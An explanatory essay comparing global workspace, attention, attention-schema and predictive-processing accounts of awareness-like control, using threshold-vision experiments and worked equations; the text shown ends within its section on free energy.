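# Attention, Relevance, Reward Prediction and Global Access: Experiments That Could Separate Rival Accounts of Awareness-Like Control

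## What the rival accounts set out to explain

The human brain takes in far more than a person can describe, remember or deliberately act on. Several theories in psychology and neuroscience try to explain what distinguishes the small share that people can use in these ways. Much of the evidence comes from experiments with images so faint that viewers notice them on some trials and miss them on others.

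Koenig and He (2025), in *Spontaneous slow cortical potentials and brain oscillations independently influence conscious visual perception*, analysed one such experiment. Eleven people watched a screen on which a faint patch of stripes, tilted one of two ways, appeared for 33 to 66 milliseconds. The experimenters set the display to each person's threshold, where they would notice about half of the patches, and on average participants reported seeing 48.9%. When they reported seeing a patch, they named its orientation correctly 96.8% of the time. When they reported seeing nothing, they had to guess, and 62.0% of their guesses were right, compared with 50% expected by chance.

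The same light reached the eye whether or not the person saw the patch, so the difference lay in the viewer, and part of it was there before the patch appeared. Koenig and He used magnetic recordings of the brain from about the 1.5 seconds before each patch. Slow fluctuations across the whole brain carried information about whether the person would see it. So did the alpha rhythm, a 7 to 14 Hz oscillation, which was weaker over the back of the head before patches that people went on to see. The two signals did not rise and fall together. In a second experiment, with pictures of faces, houses, animals and objects, the alpha difference was further forward and in the opposite direction, so a single measure of "readiness to see" cannot explain these results.

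Someone who has noticed the patch can say so. She can also keep its orientation in mind after the screen goes blank, and put it to a use that nobody mentioned beforehand, such as turning a dial to match it. Someone who missed it can do none of this, and all that is left of the patch is a small advantage in a forced guess. (Koenig and He's volunteers only answered two questions per trial, so their data show the difference in report; the rest is the wider pattern that the theories address.)

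Awareness-like control is the flexible use of information for report, deliberate action and reasoning that in humans usually goes with being aware of that information. Flexibility is the most important part of this definition, because even a missed patch influenced behaviour, though only in answers to the one question the experimenters had prepared. The term does not imply subjective experience, so researchers can ask whether an animal or a computer program has awareness-like control without first deciding whether it feels anything.

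### Access and experience

This definition relies on the philosopher Ned Block's distinction between phenomenal consciousness and access consciousness. In *On a confusion about a function of consciousness* (1995), Block describes phenomenal consciousness as experience itself, or what it is like to be in a state, and access consciousness as the availability of information for reasoning and for rationally guiding speech and action. His word for "available" was "poised", which Stoljar, in *In Praise of Poise*, takes to mean a disposition. A driver who sees a red light and says nothing about it still has access to it, because she could mention it, reason from it or brake.

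Laboratory experiments measure access, because every measurement of awareness depends on something the participant does or could do, and no instrument detects the experience directly. In *Studying unconscious processing*, a statement of method by 32 researchers with differing views, Stockart, Schreiber and colleagues (2025) therefore count a stimulus as consciously processed if the person could report having perceived it when asked. They take no position on whether people sometimes experience more than they can report.

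Victor Lamme's recurrent processing theory locates visual experience in feedback loops within the visual cortex, whether or not the rest of the brain gets the information. He presented his evidence in a 2022 debate between theorists, which *Unpacking the complexities of consciousness*, by Mudrik, Boly and colleagues, reports with later additions. When people see an array of objects and then see it again with one object changed, most of them miss the change, an effect called change blindness. But if a cue marks the right spot in the interval between the two arrays, people do recognise which item changed. Lamme infers that they had experienced the whole first array in detail and that the second array overwrote it.

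Stanislas Dehaene, the main proponent of the global workspace theory, cited a similar finding in the same debate to argue the opposite. People can become aware of a weak stimulus they would otherwise have missed if a cue arrives hundreds of milliseconds after it. He interprets this as late access to information that had been unconscious until then. Both interpretations fit both results, and testing which is right would require asking people about an experience they had no access to, which would itself give them access.

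The theorists want to explain more than access. All the proponents in that debate named experience as their target, and for the workspace and higher-order theories they described reports as a means of studying it. So an experiment can support a theory's account of access without supporting its account of experience. Phillips, in *Better methods won’t achieve consensus in consciousness science*, argues that disagreement would persist even if every laboratory adopted the recommendations of Stockart and colleagues. That is probably right about experience, but the prospects for agreement about access are better because experimenters can check what a person is able to report, hold in mind and use.

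### Measuring awareness

Koenig and He's experiment used both standard kinds of measure. The orientation question was an objective measure, because it has a right answer and the participant must choose an answer. The question "did you see it?" was a subjective measure, which has no right answer because it is about the participant's own experience.

Researchers usually express objective performance as a sensitivity score,

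$$d' = z(H) - z(F),$$

where $H$ is the proportion of signal trials on which the person answers "signal", $F$ is the proportion of other trials on which he gives that same answer, and $z$ converts a proportion into standard deviations of a normal curve. For a choice between two orientations, one of them plays the part of the signal. A score of zero means no sensitivity at all. Taking the group averages above, and supposing that nobody favoured either answer, $d'$ comes to roughly 0.6 for the missed patches and 3.7 for the seen ones.

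The simplest subjective measure is a yes-or-no answer. Stockart and colleagues report that 78% of their group preferred the Perceptual Awareness Scale, which has four steps: "no experience", "brief glimpse", "almost clear" and "clear". In confidence ratings, the person reports how sure she is that her answer was right, and in wagering tasks she bets on it. *Evidence of weak conscious experiences in the exclusion task* states that researchers typically define conscious information as information that a person can use for overt behaviour or higher-order cognition. Confidence ratings and wagering tasks rest on this idea, because judging one's own answer is a use of that kind.

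All of these run into the criterion problem. Participants with the same borderline impression can differ in whether they say they saw something, because some are more cautious. The 62% accuracy of guesses on missed trials could therefore mean that information guided the guesses without awareness, or that people had faint impressions they did not think worth calling "seen". Stockart and colleagues say there is currently no definitive way to decide between the two. Some members of the group object to the four-step scale because adding steps does not settle where to draw the line between seen and unseen.

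Objective measures have problems too. A researcher who requires chance performance may weaken the stimulus so much that it has no effects left to find. The question may also be too hard. A participant who glimpsed a pair of eyes may be unable to say whether the face was male or female, and the experimenter will wrongly count her as unaware of the face. The recommendation is that researchers collect both kinds of measure wherever possible and ask the objective question about the feature whose influence they are studying.

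People in the opening experiment also performed far better on seen trials than on missed ones, so a difference in brain activity between the two might reflect awareness, or only the stronger signal that produced the better answers. *Consciousness science* (Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth, 2025) lists signal strength, performance, memory and the act of reporting among the confounds that experimenters need to rule out.

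### Making visible things go unseen

A threshold stimulus is faint, which limits what one can learn from it. Other methods keep a stimulus from awareness by different means.

In masking, a second pattern, the mask, appears just before or after a brief target, and the viewer reports seeing only the mask. *Illuminating consciousness* (Murray, Dzirasa and colleagues, 2026) reports that the gap between the two is typically under 50 milliseconds and that the unseen target can still influence later behaviour. Masking is reliable, but it works only on targets shown for less than about 100 milliseconds.

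In attentional blink experiments, viewers look for two targets in a rapid stream of items. They often miss the second target if it arrives 200 to 500 milliseconds after the first, even though the image itself is not degraded. In inattentional blindness, a person busy with one task fails to notice something unexpected in plain view. Experimenters usually get only one clean trial of this effect per person, because asking about the unexpected object leads people to watch for another.

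In binocular rivalry, each eye is shown a different picture continuously. The viewer mostly sees one at a time, and the two alternate. This keeps an image invisible for much longer than masking does. However, *Unconscious neural processing differs with method used to render stimuli invisible* points out that the switches come at random, so the experimenter cannot choose when the image disappears or for how long.

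Treating "unseen" as one condition across these methods would be a mistake. Lamme describes an experiment by Johannes Fahrenfort and colleagues that compared masking with the attentional blink, using Kanizsa figures (arrangements of notched shapes between which people see an illusory outline). The experimenters could tell the contrast of the shapes from activity in the visual cortex under both methods. They could also detect whether the shapes had combined into the illusory figure, but masking disrupted that signal, while the attentional blink did not. Lamme interprets this to mean that masking stops the visual system from assembling the figure, whereas the blink leaves an assembled figure that the person cannot report. A claim about unconscious processing based on one of these methods may well fail under another.

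### The five accounts and two outside opponents

Each of the five accounts gives a different reason why some information comes to guide report and deliberate action while most does not.

- Global access: information becomes usable when it enters a global workspace, a limited-capacity store whose contents go out to many specialised processes at once. Entry is sudden and all-or-none, and proponents call it ignition.
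- Attention: signals compete, and those that attention strengthens get to steer behaviour. In one version the brain also maintains an attention schema, a simplified model of its own attention that helps to control it.
- Prediction and free energy: the brain predicts its sensory input, corrects the predictions when they fail, and what a person perceives is the current best guess. Free energy is a measure of how poorly the guesses fit the input, and the brain works to keep it low.
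- Reward prediction: people and animals learn from the reward prediction error, the gap between the reward they expected and the reward they got. Information that helps to predict reward gains influence over what they notice and do.
- Relevance: an agent could consider an enormous number of facts at any moment, and only a few bear on what it is doing or needs. Those few get control because some process has selected them.

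The five accounts differ in type. Cleeremans and colleagues describe predictive processing as primarily a general theory of brain function, and note that its core commitments provide no way to tell conscious from unconscious processing. Reward prediction is primarily an account of learning. The accounts also borrow from one another. Dehaene treats attention as necessary for entry to the workspace, and predictive theorists interpret attention as the weight the brain gives a prediction error according to its precision (how reliable the signal is).

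Two other theories are rivals in many of the experiments. Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with how the parts of a physical system causally constrain one another as a whole, regardless of what the system computes. Higher-order theories hold that a mental state is conscious when another state in the same mind represents or monitors it.

Mudrik and colleagues report that proponents of these positions agree on the behaviour in inattentional blindness but disagree widely about what people experience. On recurrent processing theory, the person consciously saw the unnoticed object. Melanie Boly, speaking for integrated information theory, allowed that people might experience some of the object's simple features without recognising what it was. The workspace and higher-order theorists classed perception of the object as wholly unconscious.

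The accounts are hard to separate partly because their definitions are disputed and partly because they can predict the same behaviour. Suppose a woman on a station platform is searching the crowd for her brother, knowing that he is on this train and wanting to see him. When he steps down, she spots him at once and calls out. She attended to him, expected him and reported him, and he was both a reward and the most relevant item in view. Any of the five accounts can explain why she noticed him and missed most of the other passengers. Ordinary language also combines some of these ideas. According to *Visual attention*, a review of the terms used in attention research, "attention" outside psychology most commonly means applying the mind to something so as to be aware of it.

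The overlap can persist in the laboratory. Koenig and He's volunteers attended to the screen because their task required it. They had good reason to expect a patch, since only about 5% of trials lacked one, and they had to answer questions about every trial. Reward can also affect the measurement. In *Effects of loss aversion on post-decision wagering*, Fleming and Dolan (2010) had people bet on their own perceptual judgements and varied the stakes separately from the stimulus. Changing the stakes changed how people bet, mostly by shifting how much evidence they wanted before risking money. For stimuli near threshold, the bets also became a poorer guide to whether the judgement was right, which an experimenter who looked only at the bets could have mistaken for a drop in awareness.

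## Global access and attention: what each account computes

All five accounts can explain how the woman on the platform picked her brother out of a crowd, but they differ over what happens in her brain between light from his face reaching her eye and her calling out. Global workspace theory gives the most detailed sequence of events because its proponents have built simulations of it.

### From many processes to one workspace

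The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed the theory in his 1988 book *A Cognitive Theory of Consciousness*. According to *Global Workspace Theory (GWT) and Prefrontal Cortex*, it began with the puzzle of why the stream of consciousness is serial and very limited when the nervous system does a huge amount of work in parallel, most of it unconscious. The term "global workspace" came from artificial intelligence, where it meant a short-lived shared memory that let many specialised programs work together on one problem.

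On the platform, one process in the woman's brain analyses faces, another works out where things are, and another follows the loudspeaker announcement. They run at the same time, and each can work without the others. Together they produce far more than she could act on, so their outputs compete for entry to the workspace. A sudden bang might get in because it is loud, while a grey coat gets in because she is looking for one like it. VanRullen and Kanai (2020), in *Deep Learning and the Global Workspace Theory*, attribute the first kind of entry to bottom-up attention and the second to top-down attention. In the artificial workspace they propose, a very strong or surprising signal gets in regardless of the current task.

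The winner is usually a coalition. Her brother's face, his position in the crowd and his name come from different processes but enter the workspace together, and Dehaene (2026) still holds that only one coalition can occupy it at any moment. The workspace then broadcasts its contents to the processes for speech, movement, memory and evaluation, so the process that recognised the face needs no direct connection to the one that produces a shout. The theory uses this broadcast to explain how information can be used flexibly, including in ways that nobody prepared for.

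Because the workspace holds so little, anything complicated has to pass through it in stages. *Hypothesis on the Functional Advantages of the Selection-Broadcast Cycle Structure* (Nakanishi, Baba and colleagues, 2025) describes a repeating cycle in which the result of one round can become an input to the next. For example, a woman sees her brother, remembers that he has a heavy suitcase, and looks around for a trolley. This order doesn't have to be wired in, and a phone call could change it halfway through. However, working in stages takes time and effort.

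*Information Closure Theory of Consciousness* notes that the meaning of "broadcast" becomes unclear when one tries to state it in the language of information theory. VanRullen and Kanai offer one precise version, in which each process has its own format, as vision and language do, and broadcasting translates the workspace's contents into every format at once. The contents are then available to every process, but a process acts on its translation only if it is connected to the workspace at the time, which is why people can have a thought without saying it aloud.

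Dehaene, Michel Kerszberg and Jean-Pierre Changeux gave the theory a neural basis in 1998. They proposed that the workspace consists of neurons with long axons that link distant brain areas in both directions, as Mashour, Roelfsema and colleagues explain in *Conscious Processing and the Global Neuronal Workspace Hypothesis* (2020). These neurons are densest in the prefrontal cortex and other association areas, but they occur in many regions, so the workspace is a network with no single location.

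Their 1998 model performed the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. Its workspace units became more active while the network was learning the task, when the task took effort, and after errors. Dehaene calls whichever representation wins access to such a workspace "conscious". *Apophatic science* draws the more modest conclusion from the same model that a network whose workspace combines inputs with vigilance and reward signals can learn the Stroop task without explicitly coded rules.

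### Why entry should be sudden

Workspace theorists say that information enters all at once or not at all. One equation is enough to show how that could happen:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -x + \frac{1}{1+e^{-(10x-5+I)}}$$

Here $x$ is the activity of a group of workspace neurons on a scale from 0 to 1, and $I$ is their input from the senses. The term $-x$ makes activity die away when nothing sustains it. The fraction is an S-shaped function of the group's total drive, which combines the neurons' excitation of one another ($10x$), a threshold ($-5$) and the input $I$. Time is in units of the group's time constant, which is how long unsupported activity takes to fall to about 37% of its starting level.

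Without input, activity can hold steady at about 0.007, exactly 0.5 or about 0.993. The middle level is unstable, so activity that starts below it falls to the bottom level and activity that starts above it rises to the top. If the resting group receives an input of 1.7, its activity rises to about 0.07 and stops there. With an input of 1.9, it rises close to 1, so a 12% increase in input makes the final activity about fifteen times greater.

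The tipping point lies between the two. The group can stay at a low level only while its response to a small rise in its own activity is smaller than that rise. At a steady level the slope of the S-curve is $10x(1-x)$, and the low level disappears when this slope reaches 1, at $x \approx 0.113$. Putting that value back into the equation gives

$$I = 5 - 10x + \ln\frac{x}{1-x} \approx 1.81.$$

The jump depends on feedback. If the neurons excited one another with a strength below 4 instead of 10, the slope could never reach 1, and activity would rise smoothly with the input.

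Dehaene and Changeux (2005), in *Ongoing Spontaneous Activity Controls Access to Consciousness*, found the same dependence in a much larger simulation, with spiking neurons arranged in four levels from sensory areas upwards. A very short stimulus sent a wave of activity up through the levels, which then died out. A slightly longer stimulus set off a second wave, in which the higher levels re-excited the lower ones and the whole network began to reverberate. Switching off the top-down connections removed the second wave but not the first. The shortest stimulus that could cause this ignition lasted about 5 milliseconds at a high level of simulated wakefulness and more than 30 at a low one. Below a certain level, even a strong, long stimulus failed to cause it.

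Four predictions follow for experiments.

- Late onset: near the threshold, activity has to creep past the level at which it almost balances. With an input of 1.9 it takes about 14 time units to reach 0.5, compared with about 2 for an input of 3. In Dehaene and Changeux's simulation, runs that ignited looked nearly the same as runs that failed until about 110 milliseconds after the stimulus. Mashour and colleagues put the split in human recordings at around 200 to 300 milliseconds.
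- All-or-none response: a borderline stimulus, repeated many times, should produce two clusters of responses with few in between. Dehaene and Changeux ran one 15-millisecond stimulus 100 times. The first wave appeared on most runs, while the second was either strong or missing, depending on the state of the network when the stimulus arrived.
- Persistence: once activity has passed 0.5 it stays high after the input ends, and only inhibition stronger than 1.81 will bring it down. An input of 1.9 that stops after 5 time units leaves nothing behind. In the larger simulation the ignited state lasted 200 to 300 milliseconds however brief the stimulus, and ended because the neurons gradually became less excitable. Dehaene and Changeux warn that this figure depends on their choice of settings, so the firm prediction is only that the activity outlasts the stimulus.
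- Interference between two tasks: suppose two groups of workspace neurons inhibit each other, each subtracting three times its own activity from the other's drive. An input of 3 would normally ignite the second group easily, but if the first is already active, its inhibition cancels almost all of that input. The second stimulus has to wait.

If the sensory trace of the waiting stimulus survives until the workspace is free, the person responds late, an effect called the psychological refractory period. If a mask erases the trace first, the person never sees the stimulus, as in the attentional blink.

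These predictions are not unique to a global workspace, because the equation doesn't specify where the neurons are. A strongly connected group within the visual cortex would ignite according to the same mathematics, and in Lamme's theory such local loops are enough for experience. *Bifurcation in brain dynamics reveals a signature of conscious processing* attributes the split between success and failure to two-way coupling within the global network, but a split in the recordings would not by itself show that the coupling is global. Experimenters also need to find the same information in distant areas that had no part in analysing the stimulus.

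### Attention as the gate

In the equation, $I$ stands for whatever reaches the workspace. Dehaene, Changeux and colleagues (2006), in *Conscious, preconscious, and subliminal processing*, trace this to two factors, the strength of the stimulus and the top-down attention it receives. A simple way to combine them is to multiply the strength by 1 when the person attends to the stimulus and by 0.25 when she is busy with something else. If a weak stimulus has strength 1.2 and a strong one has strength 4, $I$ exceeds 1.81 only when the stimulus is strong and the person attends to it.

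| Stimulus | Attention | Input $I$ | Outcome | Name in Dehaene and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Elsewhere | 0.3 | No ignition | Subliminal (unattended) |
| Weak | On the stimulus | 1.2 | No ignition | Subliminal (attended) |
| Strong | Elsewhere | 1.0 | No ignition | Preconscious |
| Strong | On the stimulus | 4.0 | Ignition | Conscious |

A person can miss a stimulus because it is too weak or because they aren't attending to it. The numbers here are only illustrative. A preconscious stimulus produces intense activity in sensory areas, and loops within those areas can sustain it for a few hundred milliseconds. If the person attends to the stimulus in that time, its input rises from 1.0 to 4.0 and it gains global access. Attending to a subliminal stimulus also raises its input, from 0.3 to 1.2. This can deepen the processing, sometimes as far as the meaning of a word, but the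 activity remains brief and the person has nothing to report.

Dehaene and colleagues used this scheme to explain why brain-imaging studies had disagreed. Some laboratories compared masked with unmasked stimuli while people attended to something else, and found differences only in visual areas. Dehaene and colleagues argue that these people did not consciously see the unmasked stimuli either, so the studies compared subliminal with preconscious processing. Other laboratories compared stimuli that people saw with ones they missed through inattention, and found late differences in parietal and prefrontal areas. The explanation relies on attention being necessary for awareness, which the researchers who ran the first kind of study did not accept. Dehaene and colleagues therefore want participants to report what they saw on each trial, under the same attention conditions as the comparison.

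On this account, attention is necessary for awareness but not sufficient. Mashour and colleagues later added that "attention" covers a varied set of filters, many of which may operate unconsciously, and that only the last one controls entry to the workspace. This probably describes the brain better, but it also makes the theory harder to refute, because a defender can always say that an experiment that separates attention from awareness affected an earlier filter. Ruling out this defense requires a way to identify the last filter without relying on whether the person became aware.

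### Selection as competition

Robert Desimone and John Duncan's biased competition theory addresses how neurons strengthen one signal at the expense of others, which multiplying by 0.25 or 1 does not explain. In their theory, stimuli compete to be represented, and attention influences which ones win. Graziano and Webb (2015), in *The attention schema theory*, trace this competition through every stage of the nervous system, beginning with circuits in the eye. The intensity of the stimuli mostly decides the competition at early stages, and the person's goals have more influence at later ones.

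The neuroscientists John Reynolds and David Heeger gave this idea a mathematical form in their normalisation model of 2009. In a simplified version, the response to stimulus $i$ is

$$R_i = \frac{a_i E_i}{c + \sum_j a_j E_j},$$

where $E_i$ is the excitation the stimulus produces, $a_i$ is the gain that attention gives it, and $c$ is a constant that keeps very weak signals from producing large responses. The sum in the denominator runs over all the competing stimuli, including $i$ itself. (In the full model, stimuli that are close together or similar count for more in the sum.) Dividing by the total is called divisive normalisation, and because of it a stimulus can lose strength without any change in its own excitation, simply because a rival has gained.

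Suppose that two equally strong patches each produce an excitation of 10, and that $c$ is 1. With a gain of 1 for both, the response to each is 0.48. If attention doubles the gain of the left patch, the response to it rises to 0.65 and the response to the right patch falls to 0.32. If the left patch appears alone, the response to it is 0.91 without the extra gain and 0.95 with it. Attention therefore raises the response by about 35% when there is a competitor but by only 5% when there is none, which is why attention experiments usually put more than one thing on the screen. Faint stimuli are an exception because $c$ makes up much of their denominator. For a single patch with an excitation of 0.5, doubling the gain raises the response from 0.33 to 0.50, an increase of 50%.

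In the normalisation model, responses rise smoothly with gain, without a threshold, and end when the stimulus does. The model can therefore explain which signal is strongest, but not why reports should be all-or-none or why a seen patch can stay in mind after the screen goes blank. A workspace theorist can accept the whole model and treat $R_i$ as the input to ignition. A theorist who thinks attention alone determines which signals are used has to add an account of memory, and should expect the brain's response to a borderline stimulus to vary continuously unless some later stage makes it change abruptly.

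### Attention as what makes perception conscious

The philosopher Jesse Prinz ties consciousness much more closely to attention. His theory, set out most fully in *The Conscious Brain* (2012), is that a perceptual representation is conscious when it belongs to an intermediate level of sensory processing and attention is acting on it.

The idea of an intermediate level comes from the linguist Ray Jackendoff. Early visual areas register scattered edges and patches of brightness. At the next level the brain assembles these into surfaces and objects, seen from a particular distance and side. Higher areas recognise an object, such as a chair, from any angle. A person's experience of a chair changes as she walks round it, even though she knows it is the same chair, and she never sees a collection of loose edges. Prinz concludes that experience matches the intermediate level.

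Intermediate-level representation cannot be enough for awareness, because the brain can form such representations of things that people do not notice. Prinz holds that attention is also needed. He defines attention as the process that makes a representation available to working memory (the store that keeps information in mind for a few seconds). The representation need not enter that store, so someone could experience more of a scene than she later remembers. This availability resembles Block's idea of information that is "poised" for use.

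Prinz's two conditions fit Fahrenfort's results with the Kanizsa figures. On his account, the masked figure never properly reached the intermediate level, while the figure in the attentional blink reached it but lacked attention. The workspace explanation is almost the same, with the masked figure subliminal and the other preconscious.

After attention, workspace theorists require the information to enter the workspace and spread, while Prinz requires only that working memory could take it up. The two theories also differ about abstract content. A thought about justice can enter a workspace, but it has no intermediate-level sensory form, so for Prinz a person can be conscious of it only through the words or images that accompany it. This second disagreement is hard to test because almost any method of asking people about a thought also gets them to put it into words.

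### Awareness as a model of attention

The neuroscientist Michael Graziano agrees that attention is central but gives it a different role. In his attention schema theory, awareness is the brain's model of its own attention. Graziano and Webb use the example of a person looking at an apple. Attention strengthens the visual representation of the apple, which lets her brain process its colour and shape accurately. To conclude that it is *aware* of the apple, the brain also needs information about itself and about its relation to the apple. The attention schema supplies the information about that relation.

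The model contains nothing about neurons or inhibition, because the brain can direct its attention without information about how attention works physically. Graziano (2020), in *Consciousness and the attention schema*, gives examples of what it would track instead: whether something seized attention or the person directed it, how wide and intense it is, whether a distractor is drawing it away, and how it is likely to affect memory and action. When higher cognition draws on this model, it gets a description of a power to take hold of things in the mind, with no mechanism behind it. According to Graziano, people are describing this power when they say they have subjective experience.

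He contrasts attention with blood flow in the brain, which is just as real and just as complicated. As far as anyone knows, the brain has no model of its blood flow, so people cannot report on it by introspection and have to learn about it from books.

Several commentators objected that this explains only why a brain *claims* to have experience, not why it has any. The objection is serious for an account of experience but matters less for an account of awareness-like control.

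### The argument from control

Graziano expects such a model because of a principle from engineering, that it helps to have a model of something complicated in order to control it. The brain keeps a rough model of the body, including where the arm is and how it moves, and people whose model is wrong reach to the wrong place. Graziano and Webb argue that because the brain also has to control its attention, it almost certainly has a model of attention too.

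A small calculation shows what can go wrong without one. A controller is trying to move attention from straight ahead to a point 10 degrees to the right. At each step it corrects by 80% of the distance that seems to remain, but its information about where attention is pointing arrives two steps late. It moves attention to 8 degrees, then 16, then 24, because the delayed signal still shows attention at the starting point. By the time the signal shows any movement, attention is far past the target. Attention reaches 25.6 degrees to the right, swings back to 11.5 degrees left of straight ahead, then goes out to 42 degrees to the right, and the swings keep growing.

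Now suppose the controller keeps a simple model that adds its last two commands to the delayed signal. After the first step, it can calculate that attention must already be at 8 degrees. Attention goes to 8, then 9.6, then 9.92, and settles. But if a distractor pulls attention sideways and the model fails to register the shift, the controller's commands will be wrong until the delayed signal shows the shift.

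The argument is good as far as it goes, but it does not show that a model is indispensable. A controller with no model could correct by only 20% at each step, and its swings would die out. It would take six steps to reach the 9.6 degrees that the controller with a model reaches in two. So the calculation supports the claim that a brain which has to shift attention quickly, using slow signals, would do better with a model. (Engineers have since built artificial agents with an attention schema to test whether it helps.)

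Linking a model of attention to awareness requires a separate argument, since a heating system could have a model of the room without anyone concluding that it was aware. Graziano argues from the resemblance between awareness and a model of attention. Awareness tracks attention closely but sometimes diverges from it, as a model would, and people describe awareness as something like attention without the physical details. This makes awareness a good candidate for the model, but the brain could still control attention with a model that people cannot report and base their reports of awareness on something else.

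### Attention present, awareness absent

Graziano and Webb set out five ways in which attention and awareness could be related: they are the same thing, awareness comes first, attention comes first, they are independent, or awareness is a model that helps to control attention. In workspace theory attention comes first, because it controls which information reaches the workspace. Prinz comes closest to treating the two as the same, although only for representations at the intermediate level. Graziano takes the fifth view, in which awareness is the brain's model of attention.

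This matters most when someone attends to a stimulus without being aware of it, as several experiments suggest is possible.

Workspace theorists expect this whenever attention amplifies a signal but leaves it too weak to ignite the network, as with the input of 1.2 in the table. Attention should strengthen the stimulus's effect on the person's responses, but the effect should fade quickly, and the person should be unable to use the information in a new way. If the experimenter raises the contrast while holding attention constant, the theory predicts that awareness will be absent over a range of contrasts and then appear abruptly, with the brain's late response jumping at the same point.

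Prinz's theory rules out attending to an intermediate-level representation of a stimulus without being aware of the stimulus. A defender could explain a reported example in two ways. The person may have attended to the stimulus's location rather than the stimulus itself, or attention may have strengthened the signal without making it available to working memory, which would not count as attention in Prinz's sense. The distinction between location and object is reasonable and testable, since an experimenter can cue one object rather than another at the same location. The appeal to working memory is riskier, because the theory cannot fail if the only sign that a representation was unavailable is that the person was unaware of it. The theory needs a measure of availability that experimenters can take without asking about awareness.

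On Graziano's theory, such cases are errors in the model, like a mistaken sense of where one's arm is. They should occur mostly with dim or masked stimuli, which give the brain little information for updating its model. When they occur, the person should also have less control over her attention, so that she is less able to pull it away from a distractor she has not noticed or to hold it steady when the task requires. An unseen distractor could therefore disrupt her performance more than one she sees.

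Workspace theorists can also predict some loss of control over attention without awareness. On their account, the processes that carry out deliberate plans receive only what the workspace broadcasts, so a person should have trouble countering a distractor that was never broadcast. A finding that people control attention poorly without awareness would therefore fit both theories. To favour Graziano's theory, an experiment would have to show that the control of attention itself had become unstable or inaccurate, and not only that the person lacked information about the distractor.

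Workspace theorists and Prinz rule out the opposite case, awareness without attention. Graziano and Webb think it is unlikely but possible, because the brain might attach its model of attention to the wrong stimulus. They point out that even then the signal from an unattended stimulus would be so weak that the person might be unable to report it.

A sharper test would disturb the model of attention while leaving broadcasting intact. If workspace theory is right, a person in that condition would be aware of an apple in front of her, because information about it would still reach the processes for speech, memory and planning. If Graziano is right, she could name the apple and reach for it, but her brain would lack the information needed to conclude that she was aware of it.

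## Prediction and free energy: what each account computes

Workspace and attention theories explain how far a signal from the senses travels into the brain, whereas predictive processing starts with what the brain expected before the signal arrived. The brain has no direct contact with the things around it, so it infers them from their effects on the eyes, ears and skin. It does this with a generative model, an internal model of how things in the world produce sensory input, and its best guess about those things is what the person perceives.

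### Guesses and corrections

The generative model has several levels. Lower levels represent details that change from moment to moment, such as edges and patches of brightness, while higher levels represent things that last longer, such as a face or a conversation. Each level predicts the activity of the level below it. The lower level compares the prediction with its actual activity and passes the difference, the prediction error, up. The higher level revises its estimate to reduce the error, and this repeats until the estimate settles.

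Suppose the woman on the platform sees her brother's coat on a man with his back to her. Her brain guesses that he is her brother and predicts his face. If he turns round and is a stranger, large errors travel up from the visual areas and overturn the guess. Whyte, Corcoran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Minimal Theory of Consciousness Implicit in Active Inference*, describe the usual proposal for how the cortex does this, in which cells in its deep layers hold the guesses and send predictions down, while cells in its superficial layers compute the errors and send them up. Researchers are still working out the details.

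How far a guess should move depends on how reliable the new information is. Imagine that the woman expects her brother to be 10 metres away, with a variance of 4, and that her eyes then suggest 14 metres, with a variance of 1. Precision is 1 divided by the variance, so her expectation has a precision of 0.25 and the observation a precision of 1. The best estimate is the average of the two distances, weighted by precision:

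$$\frac{0.25 \times 10 + 1 \times 14}{0.25 + 1} = 13.2$$

A simple circuit can find this answer by letting two errors pull against each other. In the version that Whyte and colleagues derive, the guess $s$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = \frac{o - s}{\Sigma_o} + \frac{s_p - s}{\Sigma_p},$$

where $o$ is the observation, $s_p$ is the prior expectation, and $\Sigma_o$ and $\Sigma_p$ are their variances. When the guess is at 10, the observation pulls it upwards with a strength of 4 and nothing pulls it back. As it rises, the first pull weakens and the second grows. At 13.2 metres both have a strength of 0.8, and the guess stops moving.

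Now suppose that fog raises the variance of the observation to 16. She still observes 14 metres, so the error is still 4 metres, but the estimate is only 10.8 metres. Her guess moves 20% of the way to the observation, compared with 80% when the view was clear.

### Attention as precision

The brain doesn't know in advance how precise a signal is, so it has to estimate precision as well as distance. If it raises its estimate for one signal, the errors from that signal influence the guess more, much as if the signal had become stronger. Predictive theorists identify attention with this adjustment. On their view, attending to something means expecting precise information from it and therefore turning up the gain on its errors. *The Predictive Processing Model of EMDR*, an article on a treatment for trauma, gives the example of a sailor in dense fog, who expects hearing to be more reliable than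 sight and so listens harder. How neurons adjust the gain is one of the less well understood parts of the theory, according to *RDoC Framework Through the Lens of Predictive Processing*.

The same idea applies when something outside the person attracts attention. Strong, sudden signals tend to contain less noise relative to their size, so the brain expects them to be precise. Rorot (2021), in *Bayesian theories of consciousness*, describes how the philosopher Jakob Hohwy applies this to change blindness. People see a picture of an aeroplane, then a second picture with an engine missing and mud splashes covering parts of the image. The splashes are conspicuous, so the brain gives high precision to the prediction errors they cause and settles on the guess that something has temporarily covered an unchanged picture. The errors from the missing engine can gain enough weight for the person to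 notice the change only after that guess has accounted for the splashes.

The observation's weight is its share of the total precision, so it falls if the prior expectation becomes more precise. Similarly, a stimulus in the normalisation model can lose strength because a rival has gained. But attention multiplies the signal in the normalisation model, whereas it multiplies the error in predictive coding. If the woman's eyes had suggested exactly the 10 metres she expected, the error would have been zero. Attending more closely would then have left her estimate unchanged but made her more certain of it, reducing its variance from 3.2 in fog to 0.8 in a clear view.

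### Free energy

For one distance, the exact answer takes a line of arithmetic. For a whole scene, the brain would have to weigh every combination of causes that could have produced the input, which is not feasible. The neuroscientist Karl Friston proposed that it minimises a quantity it can compute, variational free energy:

$$F = \underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}[q(s)\,\|\,p(s)]}_{\text{complexity}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q(s)}[\ln p(o \mid s)]}_{\text{accuracy}}$$

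Here $p(s)$ is the brain's belief about the distance before the observation, and $q(s)$ is its belief afterward. Complexity measures how far $q(s)$ is from $p(s)$. Accuracy is the log probability of the observation given the distance, averaged over $q(s)$. The table compares three estimates for the clear view, each with a variance of 0.8.

| Estimate (metres) | Complexity | Accuracy | Free energy |
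|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.40 | −9.32 | 9.72 |
| 13.2 | 1.68 | −1.64 | 3.32 |
| 14 | 2.40 | −1.32 | 3.72 |

Staying at 10 metres requires little change of belief but explains the observation badly. Moving all the way to 14 explains it best but adds more complexity than accuracy. Whyte and colleagues explain that a brain that maximised accuracy alone would fit its beliefs to random noise and have to keep revising them.

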